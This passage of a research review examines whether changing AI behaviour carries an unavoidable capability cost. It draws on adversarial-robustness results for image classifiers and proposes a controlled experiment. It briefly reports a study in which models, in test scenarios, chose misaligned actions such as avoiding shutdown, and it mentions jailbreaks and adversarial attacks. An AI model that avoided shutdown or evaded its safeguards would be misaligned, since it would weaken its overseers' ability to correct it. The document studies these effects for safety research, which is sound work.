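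The average of many weak features can predict the class almost perfectly, even though each feature alone does little better than chance. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the average of a positive example's weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then match those of a negative example, while the strong feature is still positive in 95 cases out of 100. But 5 in every 100 ordinary negative examples look the same, because their strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so if it labels them positive, it gets the 95 attacked examples right and the 5 ordinary ones wrong. Each point of clean accuracy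 lost therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. The highest possible robust accuracy is 95%, and a classifier that reaches it also has 95% clean accuracy, about 5 points lower than it could otherwise have.

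This floor is of the strongest kind because the task itself creates it. The existence argument did not rule out this kind of conflict. Tsipras and colleagues said only that such a conflict might exist for real images. They had found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in full-sized datasets, and their theorem offered a possible reason.

### Measuring whether real pictures conflict

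Two years later, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real pictures have the property that the constructed task depends on. An attacker can make a cat look like an ordinary dog only if some pictures of cats and dogs are very close together. They therefore measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any colour value.

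| Dataset | Attacker's limit | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the attacker's limit.

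Yang and colleagues then proved that this much separation is enough for a classifier to have both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. Suppose every possible picture of one class is at least 2*r* from every possible picture of another, and the classifier chooses the class nearest to the input. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2*r* from the dogs. If an attacker moves it by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from the cats and more than *r* from the dogs, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an altered picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

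The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues remains correct, but it describes data whose classes have no gap between them, because the weak features have overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Applying its proof of an unavoidable trade-off to the task people care about requires evidence that this task has the same structure, and the available measurements suggested that it does not.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion is not fully supported either, because they measured distances only between collected pictures, and the theorem requires a separation between all the pictures that could occur. They acknowledge this, but argue that any closer pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. Constructing their classifier would also require every possible picture of each class, and a developer has only the training pictures. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but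 not how to obtain one from data.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the methods of the time were failing to generalise. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training produced a network that got 99.8% of its training pictures right but only 83.5% of the test pictures. The researchers also tried adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, with TRADES, a method that balances clean against robust performance, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from not using dropout.

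### A classifier that exists but that nobody can learn

Even if robust classifiers exist, they could be hard to find. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved an extreme case of this. For any number of training examples, they constructed a family of tasks in which every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learner finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task. Yet any learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, when guessing gives 50%.

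In a hypothetical family of classification tasks, a learner gets 1,000 training examples for each task. Each example has 16 large features, each either +1 or −1, which form one of 65,536 equally likely patterns. A table hidden from the learner assigns each pattern to a class, and the family contains one task for every possible table. Each example also has a 17th feature, a tiny number whose sign gives the class. A learner that reads only this sign is always right on unaltered examples.

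An attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, which leaves the classifier with only the pattern. A perfectly robust classifier exists, because the secret table gives the right answer for every pattern. But 1,000 examples reveal at most 1,000 entries, about 1.5% of the table, and the learner can only guess the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.8%, even if it gets every revealed entry right.

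Each additional large feature doubles the size of the table, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on this number. If the inputs have *d* features, each between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands changes of size *s* to every feature, then about 37 × (1/*s*)*ᵈ* examples are enough to learn a classifier with 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large. With *s* at 0.1, that is 3,700 examples for two features and 370 billion for ten.

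The theorem shows that a limit can be irreducible for a learner with few examples without applying to all possible classifiers. For these tasks, the minimum capability cost over all possible classifiers is zero, because one classifier is both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate. But a learner with 1,000 examples cannot, on average, achieve high robustness, however much clean accuracy it sacrifices. Like the bound on limited human feedback, the theorem therefore shows that a behaviour target is unreachable, not that reaching it reduces capability. The memorisation bounds also arise from a shortage of examples.

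Real pictures have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. A standard network trained on the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variation, reached 43% test accuracy. Another trained on the components after the first 512, which hold about 2% of the variation, reached about 85%. A robust classifier can't rely on such faint signals, because an attacker can erase them. These results explain why robust learning needs more data, but they don't show that the amount needed is exponential, as it is for the secret tables.

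### How more data reduced the cost

If a lack of data causes the trade-off, adding data should reduce it. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training pictures, with compute held constant, raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 points. They also describe an argument by Raghunathan and colleagues that the extra pictures don't need human labels. A standard network labels ordinary pictures fairly accurately, so it can label a large new collection for the robust network to train on.

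This explanation fits the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a common set of attacks called AutoAttack. The networks in the table are WideResNets, and the numbers after each name indicate the network's depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 28-10, standard training | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
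| 2018 | 34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 28-10 | unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2023 | 28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together. For the 28-10 network, the capability cost fell from 5.1 points with unlabelled images to 2.3 with generated ones, while robust accuracy rose by almost 8 points. Other parts of the training also changed between these entries, so the change in data may not explain all of the improvement.

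Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one network on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. With real pictures alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a weaker attack than the leaderboard's. When nine tenths of the pictures were generated, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 94.4% and 73.8%, with no change in the network.

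More data doesn't always narrow the accuracy gap between standard and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered pictures when training data were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when data were plentiful. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) discusses the same problem. A standard classifier may improve faster with extra data because it can use faint signals that a robust one must ignore.

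The remaining loss in accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with standard ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.85 points below the best standard classifier (99.5%) but only about 1 point below the leaderboard's own standard network (94.78%).

Neither figure measures the capability lost to robustness under a fixed training budget. The best standard classifier has a different design, so 5.85 points is a poor estimate of the loss from robustness alone. The leaderboard's standard network is smaller than most of the top entries and was trained without generated pictures, so the 1-point figure is probably too low. Bunzel's comparison by architecture gives an average loss of 7.6 points across the CIFAR-10 entries, but many of those entries are old, and the comparison often substitutes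 a related network for the exact one. A fair baseline would be the same network trained on the same pictures with the same compute, but without the attacks.

Combining networks can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry, mixes the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points above the 2024 record holder's, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points below. As with a gate placed in front of an unchanged language model, the improvement requires a larger system.

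### An estimated ceiling on robustness

The holder of that record came from a study of how far this progress could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out more than 200 adversarial training runs with different network sizes, numbers of generated pictures and picture quality. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula for the loss is

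*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, and *E* remains. They converted this remaining loss to accuracy and got a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy.

They then asked whether people have the same limit. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three team members classified the attacked versions of those pictures and got about 64% right. If people also correctly classified every attacked picture that the network did, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

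Bartoldson and colleagues traced much of the human error to the attacks. They judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning the original label no longer matched what the judges (the three people and GPT-4) saw. About two fifths of these seemed to show a different class (a horse might now look like a deer). Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

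The benchmark requires the answer "horse" even if the altered picture now looks like a deer, so part of the ceiling follows from how the benchmark defines success. Similarly, an image generator that must never draw a dog will lose marks on a test that asks for labradors. The benchmark's definition also qualifies Yang and colleagues' result. Their distance-based classifier could in principle return the original label for such a picture, but it would then disagree with people about what the picture shows. The measured gap between collected pictures doesn't guarantee that every small alteration preserves what people see.

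The close match between 90% and 90.46% is weaker support than it looks. The attacks targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human figures don't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool people. The human figure would also change if another network had produced the pictures, and it comes from only three colleagues.

The prediction also relies on a very long extrapolation. By the paper's estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Its best network used a little over 10²¹, so the fitted curve is extended to about a billion times the compute of the largest run. As with plateaus in capability cost, a small error in the curve's shape could greatly change the predicted endpoint. The curve also describes only WideResNets trained by one method.

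The record has moved little since. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed the 2024 network first for CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) did the same in June. Wu and colleagues report a higher result, 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy, for a vision transformer, which uses the same architecture as language models. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and their network wasn't on the April leaderboard. If their result holds, the record has risen by 1.3 points and clean accuracy at that level by 2.1. The ceiling is still 15 points away, so slow progress near 75% can't confirm it.

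MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network, also appeared to improve robustness, reaching 75.28% robust accuracy when applied to the 2024 network. Bunzel still counts it as the most robust entry, but stronger attacks have since lowered its RobustBench figure to 73.10%, below that of the network it was meant to improve. Robust accuracy measured with a particular set of attacks is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may succeed where these failed.

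### A line that many models shared

A pattern among image classifiers shows how agreement among models can mislead. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar data, drawn from the same source as the training pictures, with their accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs collected in a different way. On many datasets, the results fell close to a single line, so a model's accuracy on familiar pictures predicted its accuracy on shifted ones, whatever its architecture.

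Both accuracies rose together, so this wasn't a trade-off. The apparent limit was the gap between them. For example, if the line pairs 80% accuracy on familiar pictures with 60% on shifted ones, a new architecture might reach 85% and 67%, which is better on both but still on the line. After hundreds of models had stayed on the line, a researcher could reasonably have suspected that the gap was a property of the task.

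CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and captions collected from the web, and could classify photographs without training on the usual labelled set. Its accuracy on shifted pictures was well above what the line predicted from its accuracy on familiar ones. In the example, this would be like scoring 80% on familiar pictures and 72% on shifted ones. CLIP's training objective and data both differed from those of the earlier models, so its result alone doesn't show what caused the improvement. But it does show that the line was not a limit on every possible model.

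The models on the line had different architectures but similar training data, so their agreement was weak evidence about models trained on other data. The evidence from the thirteen methods for erasing a horse from an image generator was similarly limited because they all edited the same model.

CLIP's training didn't solve the adversarial problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. Natural pictures of a class vary in roughly 20 independent ways. The inputs that CLIP matched strongly to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 ways, out of about 150,000 possible. The figure was about the same when the description was a string of random letters. These sets fill nearly all the space of possible pictures, so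 almost any picture is close to one that CLIP would match to the wrong description.

Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 other networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. They suggest that no network can become robust without shrinking these sets towards the human size. The pattern supports their hypothesis, but the evidence again comes only from existing networks, and a robust network with large sets would contradict the hypothesis.

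### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Robustness and clean accuracy are more closely related than most pairs of abilities in a language model. An attacker may choose to change nothing, so a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. Refusal and mathematics have no such connection, since a model can refuse dangerous requests perfectly and be unable to add. Evidence that robustness and accuracy can improve together therefore doesn't show that refusal and reasoning will.

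Robust classifiers must also behave differently around every picture, whereas a refusal target affects only some requests. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, is a closer comparison. But changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, while a small change to a picture usually leaves the right answer the same. Text has no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so nobody can measure the gap between harmful and harmless requests as simply as Yang and colleagues measured the gap between cats and dogs.

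The success of generated data may not carry over to language models either. An image generator can produce millions of pictures of horses, and the label "horse" is right for nearly all of them. Whether a language model should answer a request can depend on the developer's policy and on who is asking, so generating more requests may repeat the same uncertain judgements. The image results give more reason to expect that better data would reduce the loss of capability when the behaviour has clear labels, such as refusing to name a particular chemical.

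## Why has no floor been demonstrated, and which experiment would settle it?

Nobody has shown that changing a language model's behaviour has an irreducible capability cost, and the studies so far could hardly have shown it. Such a floor would have to hold for every method within its scope, including methods nobody has tried. Each study compares a few existing methods, and a small change in method can lower the apparent minimum.

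Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the few studies of a disposition that trains models from scratch. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. On 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents, models trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, compared with 6% for models trained with them.

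After identical instruction and preference training, the model that had seen these synthetic documents throughout pretraining averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unmodified model. Another model, which saw a tenth as many documents and only in a final billion tokens of training, averaged 47%. Using fewer documents and putting them at the end removed about half of the four-point drop, though the comparison isn't exact because the model trained this way made misaligned choices slightly more often than the one that saw them throughout (15.2% against 13.2%).

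Some of the remaining capability loss may come from the choice of tests. Tice and colleagues took their pretraining text from a collection whose creators had tuned it on four of the seven tests, and they suggest that adding untuned text would lower those scores. Consistent with this, the model that saw the documents throughout lost about 7 points on average on those four tests and 1 point on the other three. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance could account for part of a two-point difference.

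### Other gaps in the evidence

Each of these runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, yet Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest production models. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, but below 1.8 billion parameters even the unfiltered models did too badly on multiple-choice tests to show any effect of filtering. Their benchmark results therefore show the effect at only one size and can't show how it changes with model size. No study that trained language models from scratch included a reasoning model, although Huang and colleagues measured a 31-point loss in reasoning models.

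Researchers also report capability costs in units that can't be converted into one another. Tice and colleagues use benchmark points, and Wybitul and colleagues use the rise in loss from each model's starting point. Shilov and colleagues give 5% or 6% of training compute, while O'Brien and colleagues report benchmark scores and, separately, the compute their filter used. Nobody can tell from these figures which method has the lowest capability cost. Canale looked for papers that directly measure the burden of holding a fixed safety target as models grow and found none. Nobody has run Canale's own full protocol.

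The alignment tax mostly concerns a model's dispositions, but most of the clean experiments remove knowledge. The study by Tice and colleagues covers only one kind of disposition, which it measures by what models choose in short written scenarios.

Laboratories with the largest models could make the most useful comparison by testing the same model just before and just after safety training. The best-known comparisons of this kind, for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's early assistants, date from 2022. Outsiders can rarely make them on closed models because developers seldom release the earlier version. Comparing an open base model with its chat version is a poor substitute, since the two differ in much more than safety. The effects of changes to pretraining are even harder to isolate. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier laboratories already filter their pretraining data, so measuring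 any capability lost to filtering would mean training a second, unfiltered model of the same size.

### A target, a scope and a fair comparison

In a decisive experiment, researchers would register one target behaviour before training anything. Refusing medical questions would be a suitable choice because it is a disposition, the labels are fairly clear, and the training could damage the model's knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse with a single special token as well as in sentences, and got similar results. With the single token, researchers could measure refusals even in models too small to write well.

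The registered target could be for the model to refuse at least 95% of unseen medical questions and at most 1% of unseen ordinary requests. The target should also exclude superficial changes by requiring the model to still refuse at least 80% of medical questions after a fixed amount of further training on ordinary conversation.

The scope would be a fixed training budget, with the same number of parameters, the same compute and the same collection of text for every method. A gate that runs alongside the model would count towards its parameters, because otherwise the existence argument would apply and a good enough gate would bring the capability cost close to zero.

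The comparison model should be the best one that this budget allows without the target. Leaving out one subject can improve the others, as Shilov and colleagues found with biology, so researchers should train one comparison model on all the text and another without the medical text, then use whichever does better on the retain suite. Both need the same ordinary chat training as the changed models, but without the refusals. The suite should exclude any test used to tune the training text.

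### Measuring every cost in extra compute

Rathi and Radford convert loss into compute by plotting the loss of their unfiltered models against training compute on logarithmic axes and joining the points with straight lines. The lines show how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach a given loss. The researchers used this method on medical text to show how well filtering worked, but it works equally well for text the model should still predict.

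Suppose comparison models reach a loss of 3.00 on the retained subjects with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and 2.70 with 10²⁰. A changed model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a loss of 2.73. If loss falls in a straight line between the two points on a logarithmic compute scale, a comparison model reaches 2.73 with 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The changed model needed 27% more compute to reach the same loss.

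The rise in loss was only about 1% because loss falls slowly as compute grows. This also means that small errors in loss become large errors in estimated compute. If repeated runs differ by 0.1% in loss, each compute figure is uncertain by about 2.2%. Three runs of each model would measure the difference in compute to within about 3.5 percentage points, provided the researchers pool all their runs to estimate the variation between runs. They could reasonably register 5% as the margin below which a cost counts as zero.

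Researchers should do the conversion separately for each retained subject. For the larger models, they should also run benchmarks and measure calibration, because a model's loss on text may not show whether it can still solve a problem.

### Methods, structure and size

The experiment needs methods that act at different stages. Four post-hoc methods could be ordinary refusal training, gradient projection, training only selected attention heads, and blending weights. Three from-scratch methods could be adding refusal examples throughout pretraining, adding them only in the last tenth, and removing medical words from the text before refusal training. Within each group, the researchers try the same number of settings for every method, and they compare capability costs only among models that meet the target.

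To test entanglement, researchers would also train models with SGTM, which concentrates knowledge of a subject in a reserved part of the network, for half or all of the training steps. They would then apply the same four post-hoc methods to ordinary and separated models. They would convert every final loss to compute using the same curve, so any capability lost during separation would count. If editing damages the separated models less but they finish no better than ordinary ones, separation has only moved the capability loss into pretraining.

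Rathi and Radford used six model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A seventh, at 6.9 billion, would extend the range to slightly more than a hundredfold. By Canale's formula, seven sizes over that range determine the exponent of a power law to within 0.1 if the researchers know each cost to within about 16%. That precision is achievable for a cost of 50% extra compute. When the cost is 3% and the error is 3.5 points, the error is larger than the cost, so the researchers should test only whether the cost stays inside the margin.

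### An open contest

Seven methods can't represent all the others, so the researchers should publish their models, data and smallest capability losses, and invite other teams to achieve smaller ones. Entrants would work within the same training budget. The organisers would keep the final tests private and would also count the compute entrants use to label text, including that of any larger model.

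A contest with many entries could seem to refute a real floor by chance. Suppose 200 teams enter, none of them improves on the best existing method, and each measured cost has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The luckiest entry will appear about 5 points better than it is. The organisers should therefore retrain the leading entries with new random seeds and score them on fresh tests.

### Two controls with known answers

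Researchers should first test the same procedure on invented tasks whose floors they can calculate with simple arithmetic. If it misses a real floor or detects a nonexistent one, its results on medical refusals can't be trusted.

The experiment could use 10,000 made-up codes, each with a four-digit answer. Green senders and red senders submit requests, and the model sees the code but not the sender. The goal is to make the model refuse at least 95% of red requests while keeping its ability to answer green ones. In the version with a conflict, 20% of each group's requests use shared codes, which both groups send equally often. Only one group sends each of the other codes.

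A model can refuse every code that only red senders use, which blocks 80% of red requests. To reach 95%, it must also refuse three quarters of the requests that use shared codes. Those codes also make up 20% of green requests, so the model refuses 15% of green requests. Without the 95% target, it could answer every green request. The floor is therefore 15 percentage points for every method, model size and budget.

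A control would remove the shared codes. A table could then list an answer for each green code and a refusal for each red one, so the task would have no conflict and the floor would be zero. Even the smallest models in this control would have millions of weights, enough to store 10,000 four-digit answers, which contain about 133,000 bits. The green and red codes should look alike, so that imprecise methods still reduce capability somewhat.

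The table gives invented results for a procedure that works, as percentages of green requests lost.

| Task | Methods | Small model | Medium model | Large model | True floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Best post-hoc | 21.4 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 15 |
| Conflict | Best of all | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15 |
| No conflict | Best post-hoc | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| No conflict | Best of all | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

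A team that tried only post-hoc methods would see a plateau near 3 points in the task without a conflict and could mistake it for a floor. With 5,000 green test requests, the 95% interval around a cost of 15 points is about 1 point either way, so the procedure can distinguish a cost of 15 points from one of 19. A result clearly below 15 would mean the test was flawed, for example because the prompt contained a clue about who sent it. Also running the task with 5% and 10% shared codes, where the floors are 0 and 5 points, would show how closely the measured costs follow the true ones. Whoever analyses the results shouldn't know which version produced them.

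The conflict also produces a recognisable pattern in compute. The changed models never answer more than 85% of green requests, however much compute they use, while a comparison model reaches 85% with a fixed amount. Once the changed models reach that limit, doubling their compute only doubles the ratio of their compute to the comparison model's.

A second control could use ordinary language. When Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories, they knew the language of every story, so they could also train a reference model on perfectly filtered data. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model finished with roughly the English loss that a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. Testing SGTM alone would have shown a drop in English ability that filtering avoids.

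Canale warns that failures that researchers plant may be easier to find than natural ones, and the same could be true of planted conflicts. Passing both controls would show that the procedure can work, but would not guarantee that it works on medical text.

### What each outcome would support

| Result | Interpretation | Widest scope supported |
|---|---|---|
| Every post-hoc method has a cost, but retraining within the same budget has none | The loss comes from the finished model or from the ways of editing it | The trained model, with a stated limit on edits |
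| Retrained models need 6% more compute to match the comparison models at every size | The behaviour uses resources that a larger budget can replace | The training budget, with a floor of at most 6% |
| At least one method's cost falls towards zero as models grow | The task is unlikely to contain a conflict | Small models only |
| The cost levels off for every recipe, and the contest doesn't lower it | Strong evidence of a floor, without proof | The training budget, at the sizes tested |
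| The cost levels off at a height that matches a conflict measured in the requests | A floor with an identified cause | The task itself |
| Separated models lose less when edited but finish no better | Separation moved the loss into pretraining | The trained model |
| Either control gives the wrong answer | The procedure is unreliable | None |

The second and fourth rows can both hold for the same data. A steady 6% loss is an upper bound, and if the contest fails to lower it, it remains an upper bound with better evidence. Only the fifth row would justify calling the loss "irreducible" in the ordinary sense. To establish this, researchers would have to estimate how often people send the same text for permitted and forbidden purposes, and show that this overlap accounts for the loss.

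Anyone who claims a floor should say in advance what would refute it. Suppose the claim is that every method within the budget needs at least 6% extra compute. A single method would refute this if an independent team could use it to train a model three times, the model met the target on unseen tests each time, and the whole 95% interval for the extra compute lay below 6%. A larger model or an external gate wouldn't count, because the claim doesn't cover them. If the claim rests on a theorem, showing that a real model breaks one of the theorem's assumptions would remove that support, though the floor might still exist.

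### Training runs and compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with *N* parameters therefore takes about 120*N*² operations. Training one model at each of the six smaller sizes takes 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations in total. The estimates below assume three runs of every final model.

| Part of the experiment | Training runs | Compute (10²¹ operations) |
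|---|---|---|
| Two comparison models at six sizes | 36 | 3.4 |
| Three from-scratch methods at six sizes | 54 | 5.1 |
| Two degrees of separation at six sizes | 36 | 3.4 |
| Tuning the from-scratch methods | 225 | 8.8 |
| Four post-hoc methods, ten settings each | 2,160 short runs | 2.0 |
| Best from-scratch method and comparison model at 6.9 billion | 6 | 34 |
| Invented codes, four versions, six small sizes | 288 small runs | under 0.2 |

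The tuning row covers 20 settings for each from-scratch method at each of the three smallest sizes and 5 at each of the next three. The post-hoc row is based on the assumption that each run takes 1% of its model's pretraining compute. Canale's 67 correction runs, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU-hours in total, so short runs of this kind need little compute.

The total is about 5.7 × 10²² operations, less than twice the 3.14 × 10²² that O'Brien and colleagues used for a single model. They trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, so one of their runs took much more computation than a 6.9-billion-parameter run would here. At the speed they measured, the experiment would take about 28,000 GPU-hours. Small models use chips less efficiently and testing adds time, so a sensible budget would be at least double that, not including the contest.

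Compute is therefore not the main obstacle at this scale. Researchers with a fixed budget have preferred to try more interventions. Tice and colleagues, for instance, chose to train several weaker models to cover more kinds of data. Most of the proposed experiment's budget would go to repeats, tuning and comparison models, which rarely produce a new method.

A single training run for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, ten times as much as the whole programme. Any conclusion about frontier models would therefore rest on extrapolation unless a laboratory repeated the final comparison at that size.

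### How much proof is enough?

If the experiment ends with a plateau that nobody can lower or prove irreducible, some researchers would call it a floor for practical purposes, since developers have to make decisions without theorems about trained networks and may never get any. Others would reserve the word for a lower bound whose assumptions someone has checked on real models, because apparent limits in this field have often moved.

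Many decisions don't depend on whether a floor exists. A developer choosing whether to release a safer model this month needs to know the smallest capability loss achievable now. Tice and colleagues reason this way when they conclude that a loss of 2 to 4 points doesn't obviously justify rejecting their method, and they expect further work to reduce it. Both views are compatible with any floor between zero and the measured loss.

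Whether a floor exists matters more when deciding whether to keep looking for a better method. Suppose a laboratory loses 6% of a $1 billion training budget, or $60 million, and could spend $2 million on research into avoiding the loss. The research is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Even if the laboratory is 90% sure that the floor is real, and gives the research only a 50% chance of success if it isn't, the overall chance is 5%, which is high enough to continue. Convergent evidence that would convince most readers of a paper can therefore be too weak to justify stopping. A mistaken belief in a floor can also persist because it discourages the research that could correct it.

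Requiring proof also has difficulties, because a proof about real models rests on assumptions that have to be checked by measurement. Wang and colleagues estimated one constant in their erasure theorem from hundreds of pairs of prompts, and another pair could have given a higher value. A bound checked this way is therefore partly empirical, and its assumptions need testing on every model it is supposed to cover.

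Canale proposes a rule for a related question, whether the effort needed to align a model grows faster than the model itself. An answer counts only if it holds under two different measures of effort, and with both a fixed evaluator and one that grows stronger with the model. Otherwise the result is "undetermined". Canale acknowledges that neither of the studies in Canale's own work meets this rule. A similar category would be useful for capability costs, because researchers could report a persistent plateau without having to call it avoidable or irreducible.

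The dispute would largely end if a lower bound on the capability cost were close to the lowest cost observed. In the task with shared codes, arithmetic gives a floor of 15 points and the best invented method reaches 15.2, so only 0.2 points remain in question. For a language model, a checked lower bound of 4% extra compute and a working method that needs 5% would settle the matter almost as well, for the cases the bound covers. Researchers have many observed values but no checked lower bound above zero.
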